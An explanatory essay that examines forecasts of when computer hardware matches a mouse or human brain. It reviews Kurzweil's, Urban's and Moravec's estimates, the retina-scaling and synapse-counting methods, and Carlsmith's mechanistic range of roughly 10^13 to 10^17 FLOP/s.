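# When does computer hardware match a brain? The claims of a mouse on a chip and a human brain by 2023 to 2025

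## What the claims say and how they are built

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to work out when computers will have as much processing power as a brain. They usually start with a brain estimate, the number of operations per second a computer would need to match a given brain. They then find how much computing a fixed sum of money buys today and extend the trend in computing until it reaches the brain estimate. The year it does so is the brain-equivalence date.

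Two results of this method became widely known. One is that a cheap computer, or in some versions a single chip, came close to a mouse's brain in the 2010s. The other is that computer hardware matches a human brain around 2023 to 2025. Those years have passed, but both claims are hard to check against real machines because their short forms don't specify the kind of machine or the kind of match.

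### Where the dates come from

The dates given in the popular press for matching a human brain mostly trace back to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that $1,000 would buy "one Human Brain capability", which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, "around the year 2023", but later in the same essay he predicted that personal computers would reach that level by around 2020. Edge's *The Singularity*, a published talk that uses the same figure for the brain, gives the wait as "about twenty years".

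The dates changed slightly as the claims spread. In a timeline of Kurzweil's predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 (half the brain estimate of 2001), and computers simulate the entire human brain in 2025. Time magazine profiled Kurzweil in 2011, and The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the profile to five predictions. The one about computers was that they would think like humans by the end of the 2020s, which was no longer a claim about hardware.

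Tim Urban compared computers with both mouse and human brains in "The Road to Superintelligence" (2015), a post on his blog *Wait But Why*. He wrote that $1,000 computers already beat the mouse brain and were at about a thousandth of human level, which put an affordable computer as powerful as a human brain on pace to arrive by 2025. Many people encountered the claims in this form. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) guessed that Urban's two posts on superintelligence were among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book.

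The single-chip version has no clear author. It also differs from Urban's claim, because a chip can cost far less than $1,000 or many times more.

### What the numbers count

Brains process information largely through cells called neurons. A neuron sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger a release of chemicals that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the count Muehlhauser cites, and roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (100 trillion to a quadrillion), according to Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Carlsmith did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30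 experts, and his is the most careful treatment of the question so far.

Engineers most often rate computers in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. To give a FLOP/s figure for a brain, a forecaster therefore has to decide how much arithmetic one biological event counts as, and nobody can measure that directly.

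Older forecasts use other units. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he put human intelligence at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Kurzweil used calculations per second (cps), and for the brain he counted each event at a connection between neurons as one calculation.

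People often treat these units as interchangeable. That may be fine for rough purposes, but the conversion can hide large differences. Kurzweil's chart, for example, plots ordinary calculators and computers for the twentieth century, but its projection from 2000 onward assumes machines doing "neural net connection calculations". He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, a factor he reckoned was worth about six years at the pace of 2001. His assumptions therefore put the date for an ordinary $1,000 computer some years after 2023.

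There are complications on the hardware side too:

- The speed in a chip's specification is its peak rate, which real programs seldom reach. Carlsmith's figure for the V100, a graphics chip of the kind that AI developers use for bulk arithmetic, is "up to" about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the "up to" matters.
- A chip does more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. The number of bits is the precision, and a speed without a precision is ambiguous. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which models the brain as a computer architecture, at least specifies it: its estimates for the human brain run from 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s at double precision, that is, with 64 bits per number.
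- Memory limits what a machine can hold, whatever its speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's storage at about 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes.
- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a machine can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. Suppose a program keeps one byte for each of 10^14 synapses and has to read every byte once a second. The machine must then move 100 trillion bytes a second, and if it can't, its arithmetic circuits will sit idle much of the time.

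Carlsmith acknowledges that focusing on FLOP/s is narrow for this reason. Muehlhauser suggested TEPS (traversed edges per second) as another good metric, since it measures how quickly a machine passes information between its parts. The well-known dates are still based on calculations per second.

### Three inputs

Every forecast of this type needs an estimate for the brain, a class of machine and a growth trend. "Hardware matches the brain" has no definite meaning until all three are specified.

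The predicted date depends heavily on the class of machine. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil used a single estimate for the human brain, 2 × 10^16 cps, and predicted that supercomputers would reach it by 2010, that $1,000 would buy it around 2023, and that one cent would buy it around 2037. Those dates span 27 years. Urban's essay also has a gap between classes of machine. He noted that Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that cost $390 million, had already passed the human figure by 2015, ten years before his date for an affordable machine.

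The comparison varies even more when the brain estimate changes too. Carlsmith gave two hardware speeds for 2020. The V100 chip cost about $10,000 and had a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s, while Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17. The table compares both with three estimates for the human brain, and adds what $1,000 would have bought at the V100's price. It treats instructions, calculations and floating-point operations as equal, which favors one side of the comparison, though it isn't obvious which.

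| Estimate for the human brain | $1,000 worth of V100 | One V100 chip | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 per second | a tenth | equal | 4,000 times over |
| Carlsmith, 10^15 per second | a hundredth | a tenth | 400 times over |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 per second | 1/2,000 | 1/200 | 20 times over |

In 2020, one person could have said that a single chip matched a human brain, and another that affordable hardware still fell short by a factor of 2,000, without either making an arithmetic error.

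Forecasters use a growth trend to estimate the year when a gap like that will close. They usually work with price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and its doubling time. Kurzweil plotted instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century, in a chart that he also presented in Scientific American. He concluded that price-performance was by then doubling every year.

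Urban's date depends heavily on that pace. To go from a thousandth of a human brain in 2015 to a whole one in 2025, price-performance has to grow a thousandfold, doubling every year. But Urban cited Moore's law in support, which he described as a doubling roughly every two years, and that gives a factor of 32 over a decade. With the same starting point, brain estimate and $1,000, a two-year doubling time moves the date from 2025 to about 2035.

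### Doing the brain's tasks, copying the brain, and being intelligent

Even with all three inputs settled, "match" can mean different things. It can mean a functional match, in which the computer does the tasks that a brain does, by whatever method, or brain emulation, in which the computer reproduces a particular brain's processes at some chosen level of detail. Popular claims tend to mix up the two meanings and to add that a machine of the right speed will be intelligent. Computerwoche's timeline gives separate dates for the calculating speed (2020), the simulated brain (2025), and machine intelligence that matches human intelligence (2030).

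Carlsmith wanted to estimate the functional match. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can try to work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the same job, but you won't know the minimum, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges. You also won't know how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge, which Carlsmith considers an ill-posed question unless it is made more specific. His conclusion is likewise about how much is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

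Emulating a brain can take far more computing power than matching its function. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil estimated in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that 10^16 cps would be enough for a functional match of all the brain's regions, but that emulation would take close to 10^19, because he allowed about a thousand calculations for each event at a synapse. At Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, hardware would take about ten years to improve a thousandfold. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" and repeats the range from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which runs from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s depending on how much biological detail the emulation has to include. Even at Kurzweil's pace, hardware would take about fifty years to get from the bottom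 of that range to the top.

Muehlhauser expected brain-scan resolution and neuroscience to lag far behind computing power. If he is right, computing speed is probably not the largest obstacle to emulation, and a brain-equivalence date for emulation marks only the year when that obstacle goes away.

The forecasters were more careful about intelligence than retellings of their claims suggest. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and regarded the software as the more important half of the problem. Urban also wrote that computing power alone would not make a computer generally intelligent. Carlsmith added that in machine learning, where developers produce software by training it, a computer that can run a finished system may be much too small to train it, because training means running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by the AI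 company DeepMind, trained on about five million games.

An AI as intelligent as the brain may not need hardware that matches it. Muehlhauser quoted Urban's premise that such an AI must equal the brain's computing capacity, and replied that this does not follow. An artificial design could differ from the brain as much as a plane differs from a bird, and an efficient one might need much less computing. This seems logically right, because a brain shows that some amount of computation is enough but can't show that less would fail. Muehlhauser did grant that more computing power lets designers use less efficient designs, so an estimate of the brain's capacity may still be a reasonable guide to when building such an AI gets easier.

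More recent writers tend to expect less from the comparison. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts 10^16 FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent", notes that estimates vary a hundredfold, and treats the unit as a rough way to tell whether an amount of computing corresponds to something like one mind or a million.

Moravec also treated speed and intelligence separately. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 trillion instructions per second by scaling up from the retina. This is the lowest of the three estimates in the table, and a single chip could reach it on paper by 2020. Yet in his 1999 article, he predicted that robots with computers of that speed would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050.

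## Estimating the brain from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) explained how he reached his estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second. He chose a piece of nervous tissue that does a job computers could already do, worked out how much computing the job takes, and scaled the answer up to the size of the whole brain.

He chose the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye. It contains about 100 million neurons, and it does more than pass on what its light-sensitive cells pick up. Other cells compare the light at neighbouring points and at successive moments, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, and Moravec counted each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs do similar work on video images, and he had been writing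 such programs since the 1970s. The rest is multiplication:

- The retina makes about a million detections in each image, one per fibre.
- A program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so an image takes 100 million instructions.
- The retina gets through about ten images a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to keep up with it.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

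Moravec based his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina on a comparison between tissue and programs that already existed. Multiplying it by 100,000 to estimate the whole brain assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

### How many retinas fit in a brain

The figure of 100,000 is also rougher than it looks. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only 30,000 times as large. The ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina is about 5.5 millimetres on a side, which is one of many sizes that fit "less than a centimetre".

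Two years later, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gave quite different dimensions for the patch of retina, a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. Its volume is then 0.04 cubic centimetres if square and a little over 0.03 if round, which makes the brain between 37,500 and 48,000 times as large.

Moravec's own measurements point to roughly 30 to 50 million MIPS for the brain, which he rounded up to 100 million. A factor of two or three doesn't matter much in a calculation of this kind. The gap may even disappear, because in 2000 he also raised his estimate for a detection from about 100 instructions to "a few hundred". At 300 instructions per detection, the retina comes to 3,000 MIPS, and 40,000 retinas come to 120 million. Moravec knew that scaling up at all was the larger risk, and called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

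### What 1,000 instructions per neuron can do

Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec wrote that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. At that rate, the program would have one instruction per spike. His figure is instead an estimate for matching the brain's function with very efficient programs that reproduce what an assembly of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. An assembly of that size gets a million instructions per second.

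The retina estimate allows even less computation per neuron. Its 1,000 MIPS, spread over 100 million neurons, come to ten instructions per second for each, which is too few to simulate a neuron. The vision program needs so few because it computes edges directly instead of simulating neurons. To extend the estimate to the whole brain, Moravec had to assume that similar shortcuts exist for memory, language and planning, though nobody in 1998 had a program that could do the brain's work in those areas.

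The journal also published a discussion of the paper, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), in which Moravec answered most of the commentators' objections. Paul Hughes argued that if microtubules, which are fine structures inside neurons, take part in the brain's computing, the estimate has to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the retina as a working whole, not from its neurons, and that a computer with 1,000 MIPS can produce results similar to the retina's whatever goes on inside its cells.

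This is a good reply as long as the program does everything the retina does, and Moravec granted that the retina might produce results nobody yet suspected. Some evidence suggests that the program falls short. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, told Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019) that the retina probably has a hundred types of cell and that it adjusts to changes in lighting over seconds to minutes. Moravec had counted five kinds of neuron. The models of 2019 could account for about 80 percent of the variation in the retina's responses to natural scenes. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith noted that some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, though he considered them very weak evidence. 1,000 MIPS is probably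 a low estimate for a complete retina.

One could test Moravec's number by replacing a retina with a computer and checking whether the patient can see. According to Meister, after thirty years of work on artificial retinas, the people who received them were still functionally blind. But he blamed the connection between the electrodes and the nerve fibres, and said that people in the field generally agree the computing is not the obstacle. The implants therefore neither confirm Moravec's number nor count against it.

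### Memory and chess as checks

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by assuming that most of it is in the synapses and that each synapse holds about a byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would store 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, roughly the same ratio that computers had kept since the first electronic machines. He took this to mean that his estimates of memory and speed agreed.

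It is weak support. The figure of one byte per synapse was an assumption, though one of the commentators, Anders Sandberg, thought experience with modelling supported it. The number of synapses could also be ten times higher. The ratio varies widely among computers too. By Moravec's account, Apple sold Macintoshes of the same half-MIPS speed with anything from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes, a 32-fold range. He explained the ratio by saying that people want computers to respond at a human pace, and a computer with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second. That makes a similar ratio in the brain unsurprising, but the ratio can't determine the brain's speed to within a factor of ten.

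Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. It used 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, unlike almost anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the close match supported his estimate from the retina.

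Deep Blue's rating of 3 million MIPS doesn't depend on the retina, but the figure of one thirtieth for Kasparov's efficiency does. Moravec got it by dividing Deep Blue's rating by his brain estimate, and he had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov uses his brain. If the brain estimate had been ten times lower, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about a third, and if it had been ten times higher, 1/300. Either would have sounded plausible for a brain that didn't evolve to play chess, so the check can't distinguish a brain estimate of 10^13 from one of 10^15.

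Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS sets a lower limit on the brain's computing power only if Kasparov's way of playing takes as much computing as Deep Blue's, and he wasn't searching 200 million positions a second. Moravec also wrote that chess programs had improved through a handful of good ideas as well as through speed. The figure is the computing power that one way of playing chess needed with the programs of the 1990s.

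In the commentary, systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips, added to a good desktop computer, could do the work of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips and be reprogrammed for other tasks. If so, he argued, the hardware for human-level AI was already available in 1998. His argument holds only if those other tasks suit the chips as well as chess does. Moravec's paper rated Deep Blue at only 1,000 MIPS for anything other than chess, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

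### How the estimate grew from 10^12 to 10^14

The 1998 figure was the last of Moravec's three estimates of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate, in an essay he began in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second. He reached it by comparing switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and that each can change state once every millisecond. This comes to 40 trillion bits per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, reached at most 10 million bits per second. Moravec concluded that a brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s, although his figures give a ratio of four million or more. A PDP-10 executed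 about a million instructions per second, so a million of them would execute about 10^12 instructions per second.

The same essay contains an early version of the argument from vision. A simple operation on an image of a million points took the PDP-10 at least 160 seconds, or about 160 instructions per point, which is close to the "about 100" of 1998, two decades later. Moravec took the brain's visual system to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and to handle ten images a second. It would therefore carry out 10,000 operations a second, and matching it would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then cut this to 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

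Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, claimed to have derived the factor of one million in two ways. The two estimates agree less closely than this suggests, because one counted switching events in the whole brain, while the other covered only vision and came to a million only before he reduced it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed with the whole approach. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), he wrote that the computers of the time could achieve human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He added that if seeing an image takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if known methods lacked only speed, he should have been able to show a slow computer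 seeing as well as a person does. The same objection can be made to Moravec's later versions of the argument.

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation to make a more rigorous case in his book *Mind Children*. He dropped the switching events and started from the known function of the retina, which he put at a billion operations per second, the figure he still used in 1998. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot*, he expressed this as ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, with one Cray 2 matching one retina. The source of the factor of ten thousand is unclear, because the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000.

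For his next book, *Robot*, he still started from the retina and scaled up by volume, on the grounds that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than neurons in the retina. This gave an estimate of 10^14. The last tenfold increase thus came from how he scaled up to the brain, since his figure for the retina had not changed. The increase had little effect on his forecast dates because the price of computing was falling faster than he had expected.

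### Sandberg's objections

Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, called Moravec's estimates "fairly robust" in the peer commentary, but then gave several reasons to doubt them.

Sandberg objected to MIPS as a unit because a computer's rating depends on the test program and on how much work each instruction does. Moravec answered that he took his ratings from several sets of test programs, which usually agree to within a factor of two. That is good enough for ordinary computers, and Sandberg accepted that the problem matters less when the estimates are only good to a factor of ten. It matters more for unusual machines. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors spent so long passing data around that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop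 computer.

Sandberg thought it more serious that the retina may not be typical. It is highly optimised and repetitive, and has to be flat to work, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit more computing into the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He argued that the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, and his estimate for the brain would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

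Specialists still differ on how well the retina represents the rest of the brain. Meister didn't think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, although it probably changes less with experience. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina than to those based on the brain's own mechanisms, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

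Sandberg also rejected the comparison by volume, because the two tissues have different structures, and proposed counting neurons instead. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina at 10^8, so the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Moravec had multiplied the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000. Sandberg's ratio gives a brain estimate of only 1 to 10 million MIPS. If his ratio is right, Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be 10 to 100 times too small. The table keeps the retina at 1,000 MIPS and changes only the ratio.

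| Brain compared with retina | Ratio | Brain estimate, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| By neurons, Moravec's 1998 counts | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| By neurons, top of Sandberg's range | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| By volume, retina 1 cm square and 0.5 mm thick | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| By volume, retina 2 cm wide and 0.1 mm thick | 37,500 to 48,000 | 4 to 5 × 10^13 |
| By volume, as Moravec rounded it | 100,000 | 10^14 |

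In his reply, Moravec didn't mention the slip and defended using volume. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a reasonable argument for preferring volume to a count of cells, but it assumes that evolution packed computing into both tissues about equally well, and Moravec had just conceded that it may not have.

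Another of Sandberg's estimates does come out higher than Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons each and supposed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the brain needs 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec didn't think counting switching events was a useful way to measure computation. He wrote, "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." His own first estimate, however, had counted switching events.

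## Estimating the brain by counting signals at synapses

Sandberg's figure of 10^16 comes from the most common way of estimating the brain's computing power, which is to count the signals that pass through its synapses. The forecaster multiplies four numbers:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The third number is roughly an average neuron's firing rate, because each spike travels to all the synapses at the end of the neuron's fibre. The fourth is a judgment about how much arithmetic to count for each signal.

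Carlsmith collected estimates of this kind going back to 1989 and found that they range from about 10^12 to 10^17. The table breaks down Kurzweil's estimate and four others, by Ralph Merkle (1989), Robert Freitas (1996), Nick Bostrom (1998) and Max Tegmark (2017).

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | about 10^12 |
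| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | about 10^17 |

Freitas counted a signal as one bit and 64 bits as one operation, while Bostrom counted a signal as five bits and each bit as an operation. Most estimates of this kind differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. They all count signals, so if that is a bad way to measure computing, they are all wrong. Several of them come out near 10^16, but because they share a method, their agreement is weak evidence for that figure.

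### Kurzweil's 200 signals per second

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave the brain 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and had every connection perform 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He described these estimates as "conservatively high". That is certainly true of the 200, but not of the figure of 1,000 connections, which is at the bottom of the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000.

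The essay doesn't explain where the 200 comes from. In a passage from his 2005 book that Carlsmith quotes, Kurzweil reached about 10^16 from a "reset time" of five milliseconds. A connection that needs five milliseconds to reset can handle at most 200 signals per second, so the 200 is best read as a maximum.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly give average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

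The brain's energy supply sets a firmer limit, because each spike uses energy. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex can sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron, or 0.94 if he chose assumptions that all underestimated the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Carlsmith gave these calculations the most weight and settled on a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

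With one signal per second in place of 200, and everything else as Kurzweil had it, the sum becomes:

10^11 × 10^3 × 1 = 10^14 calculations per second

At one signal per second, the brain estimate falls by a factor of 200 to 10^14, the figure Moravec got from the retina. At 0.1 signals per second, it falls to 10^13. Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 would shift them by between seven and eight years.

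An ordinary computer can use the same arithmetic circuits for one synapse after another, so it only has to keep up with the total number of signals. That total depends on the average firing rate, because the brain doesn't have the energy to run all its neurons at full speed. Using the maximum rate still has some justification. Chip makers also advertise peak rates, and a machine with a separate circuit for every synapse would need each circuit to be fast enough for its busiest moments, even if it sat idle the rest of the time. Kurzweil did expect future machines to use specialised circuits for neural-network calculations.

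### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Even with a corrected firing rate, the estimate still depends on how much arithmetic each signal needs and whether a computer must calculate anything besides signals. Carlsmith addressed both questions with what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. He trusted this method the most of the four he used.

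He focused on signals between cells to decide how much detail a model needs. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He separately estimated the computation needed for synaptic transmission, determining when a neuron fires, and learning.

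The older estimates cover synaptic transmission. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the general abilities of a person), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that the top of this range is too high. He thought 10^14 synapses was a much better guess than 10^15, partly because the higher figure doesn't account for how few synapses many neurons outside the cortex have.

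In the simplest model, each signal takes one floating-point operation. A spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this by adding one number, the synapse's weight, to a running total. The weight doesn't have to be precise. Carlsmith found estimates of the information in a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage ranging from a fraction of a bit to about seven bits. He guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, instead of the standard 32-bit.

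For the high end, he allowed 100 operations per signal. Of these, 40 match the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest are a margin for anything else the simple model misses. His estimate for synaptic transmission therefore ranges from 10^13 FLOP/s (the fewest signals at one operation each) to 10^17 FLOP/s (the most signals at 100 each).

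The next part of the estimate is the computation needed to combine the signals a neuron receives and determine whether it fires. This may add a significant amount, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second, whereas it needs to work on a synapse only when a signal arrives, once a second or less. The table gives three of the models that Carlsmith considered.

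| Model of the neuron | Operations per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 10,000 | about 10^17 |

The simple unit outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to calculate how electrically charged particles flow through the cell's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model to produce the same variety of firing patterns with only two equations.

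Carlsmith thought that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require, and used it as his high end. Simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well. In one review, they matched 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters had injected current directly into the bodies of cells in a dish, which bypasses any processing in the branches where signals normally arrive. These results are therefore reasonable evidence about how a neuron turns current in its cell body into spikes, but little evidence about how its branches process signals before that.

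Learning is harder to budget for, because nobody knows what rule the brain follows when it strengthens or weakens a synapse. Carlsmith allowed another 1 to 100 operations per signal, and had several reasons for thinking this generous enough:

- Some of the changes are rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks.
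- Simple learning rules are cheap. A rule that adjusts a synapse according to whether the cells on either side of it have fired takes perhaps three to five operations per adjustment.
- In artificial neural networks, the standard way of learning roughly doubles the computing that the network needs.
- By Lennie's figures, more than half of the energy used in the cortex goes on ordinary signalling. If energy is any guide to computing, learning should less than double the total.

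The argument from energy is probably the weakest of these, since a process can use very little energy and still take a lot of arithmetic to model. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, also suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so the estimate would have to rise if he is right.

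Each of the three parts comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave the same range for the total, since a factor of three makes little difference to a range this wide. He expected the brain's other ways of signalling to add little. The arguments for a total above 10^17 FLOP/s depend on how much biological detail a model needs.

The ends of the range for synaptic transmission are less likely than the middle. An estimate of 10^13 requires the lowest figures for synapses, firing rate and operations per signal, and 10^17 requires the highest figures for all three. The midpoint, in powers of ten, is 10^15.

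The whole range also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no signal is passing through it. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before counting the operations in each. Carlsmith regarded this as an engineering problem, and some newer chips skip multiplications by zero. On a chip that can't skip them, the low estimates aren't achievable in practice.

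### Three other methods

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Kurzweil's 2005 book used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation took about 10^8 calculations per second, which is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. He also got an estimate of 10^14 from programs that locate sounds as the auditory system does. Both estimates are lower than the one he got by counting signals at synapses.

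Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex with programs that recognise images. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The primary visual cortex has between 0.3 and 3 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives only 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

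This is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex does much more than classify pictures. It also takes part in movement control, prediction and learning. The networks of 2020 sorted pictures into about a thousand categories and, on altered images, made mistakes that no person would make. Given these problems, Carlsmith took the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

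A functional estimate can show that a given amount of computing is enough for one part of the brain, provided the program does that part's job. It can't show that less would not be enough, or that the rest of the brain computes at the same rate per neuron. Most of the uncertainty comes from assuming the same rate.

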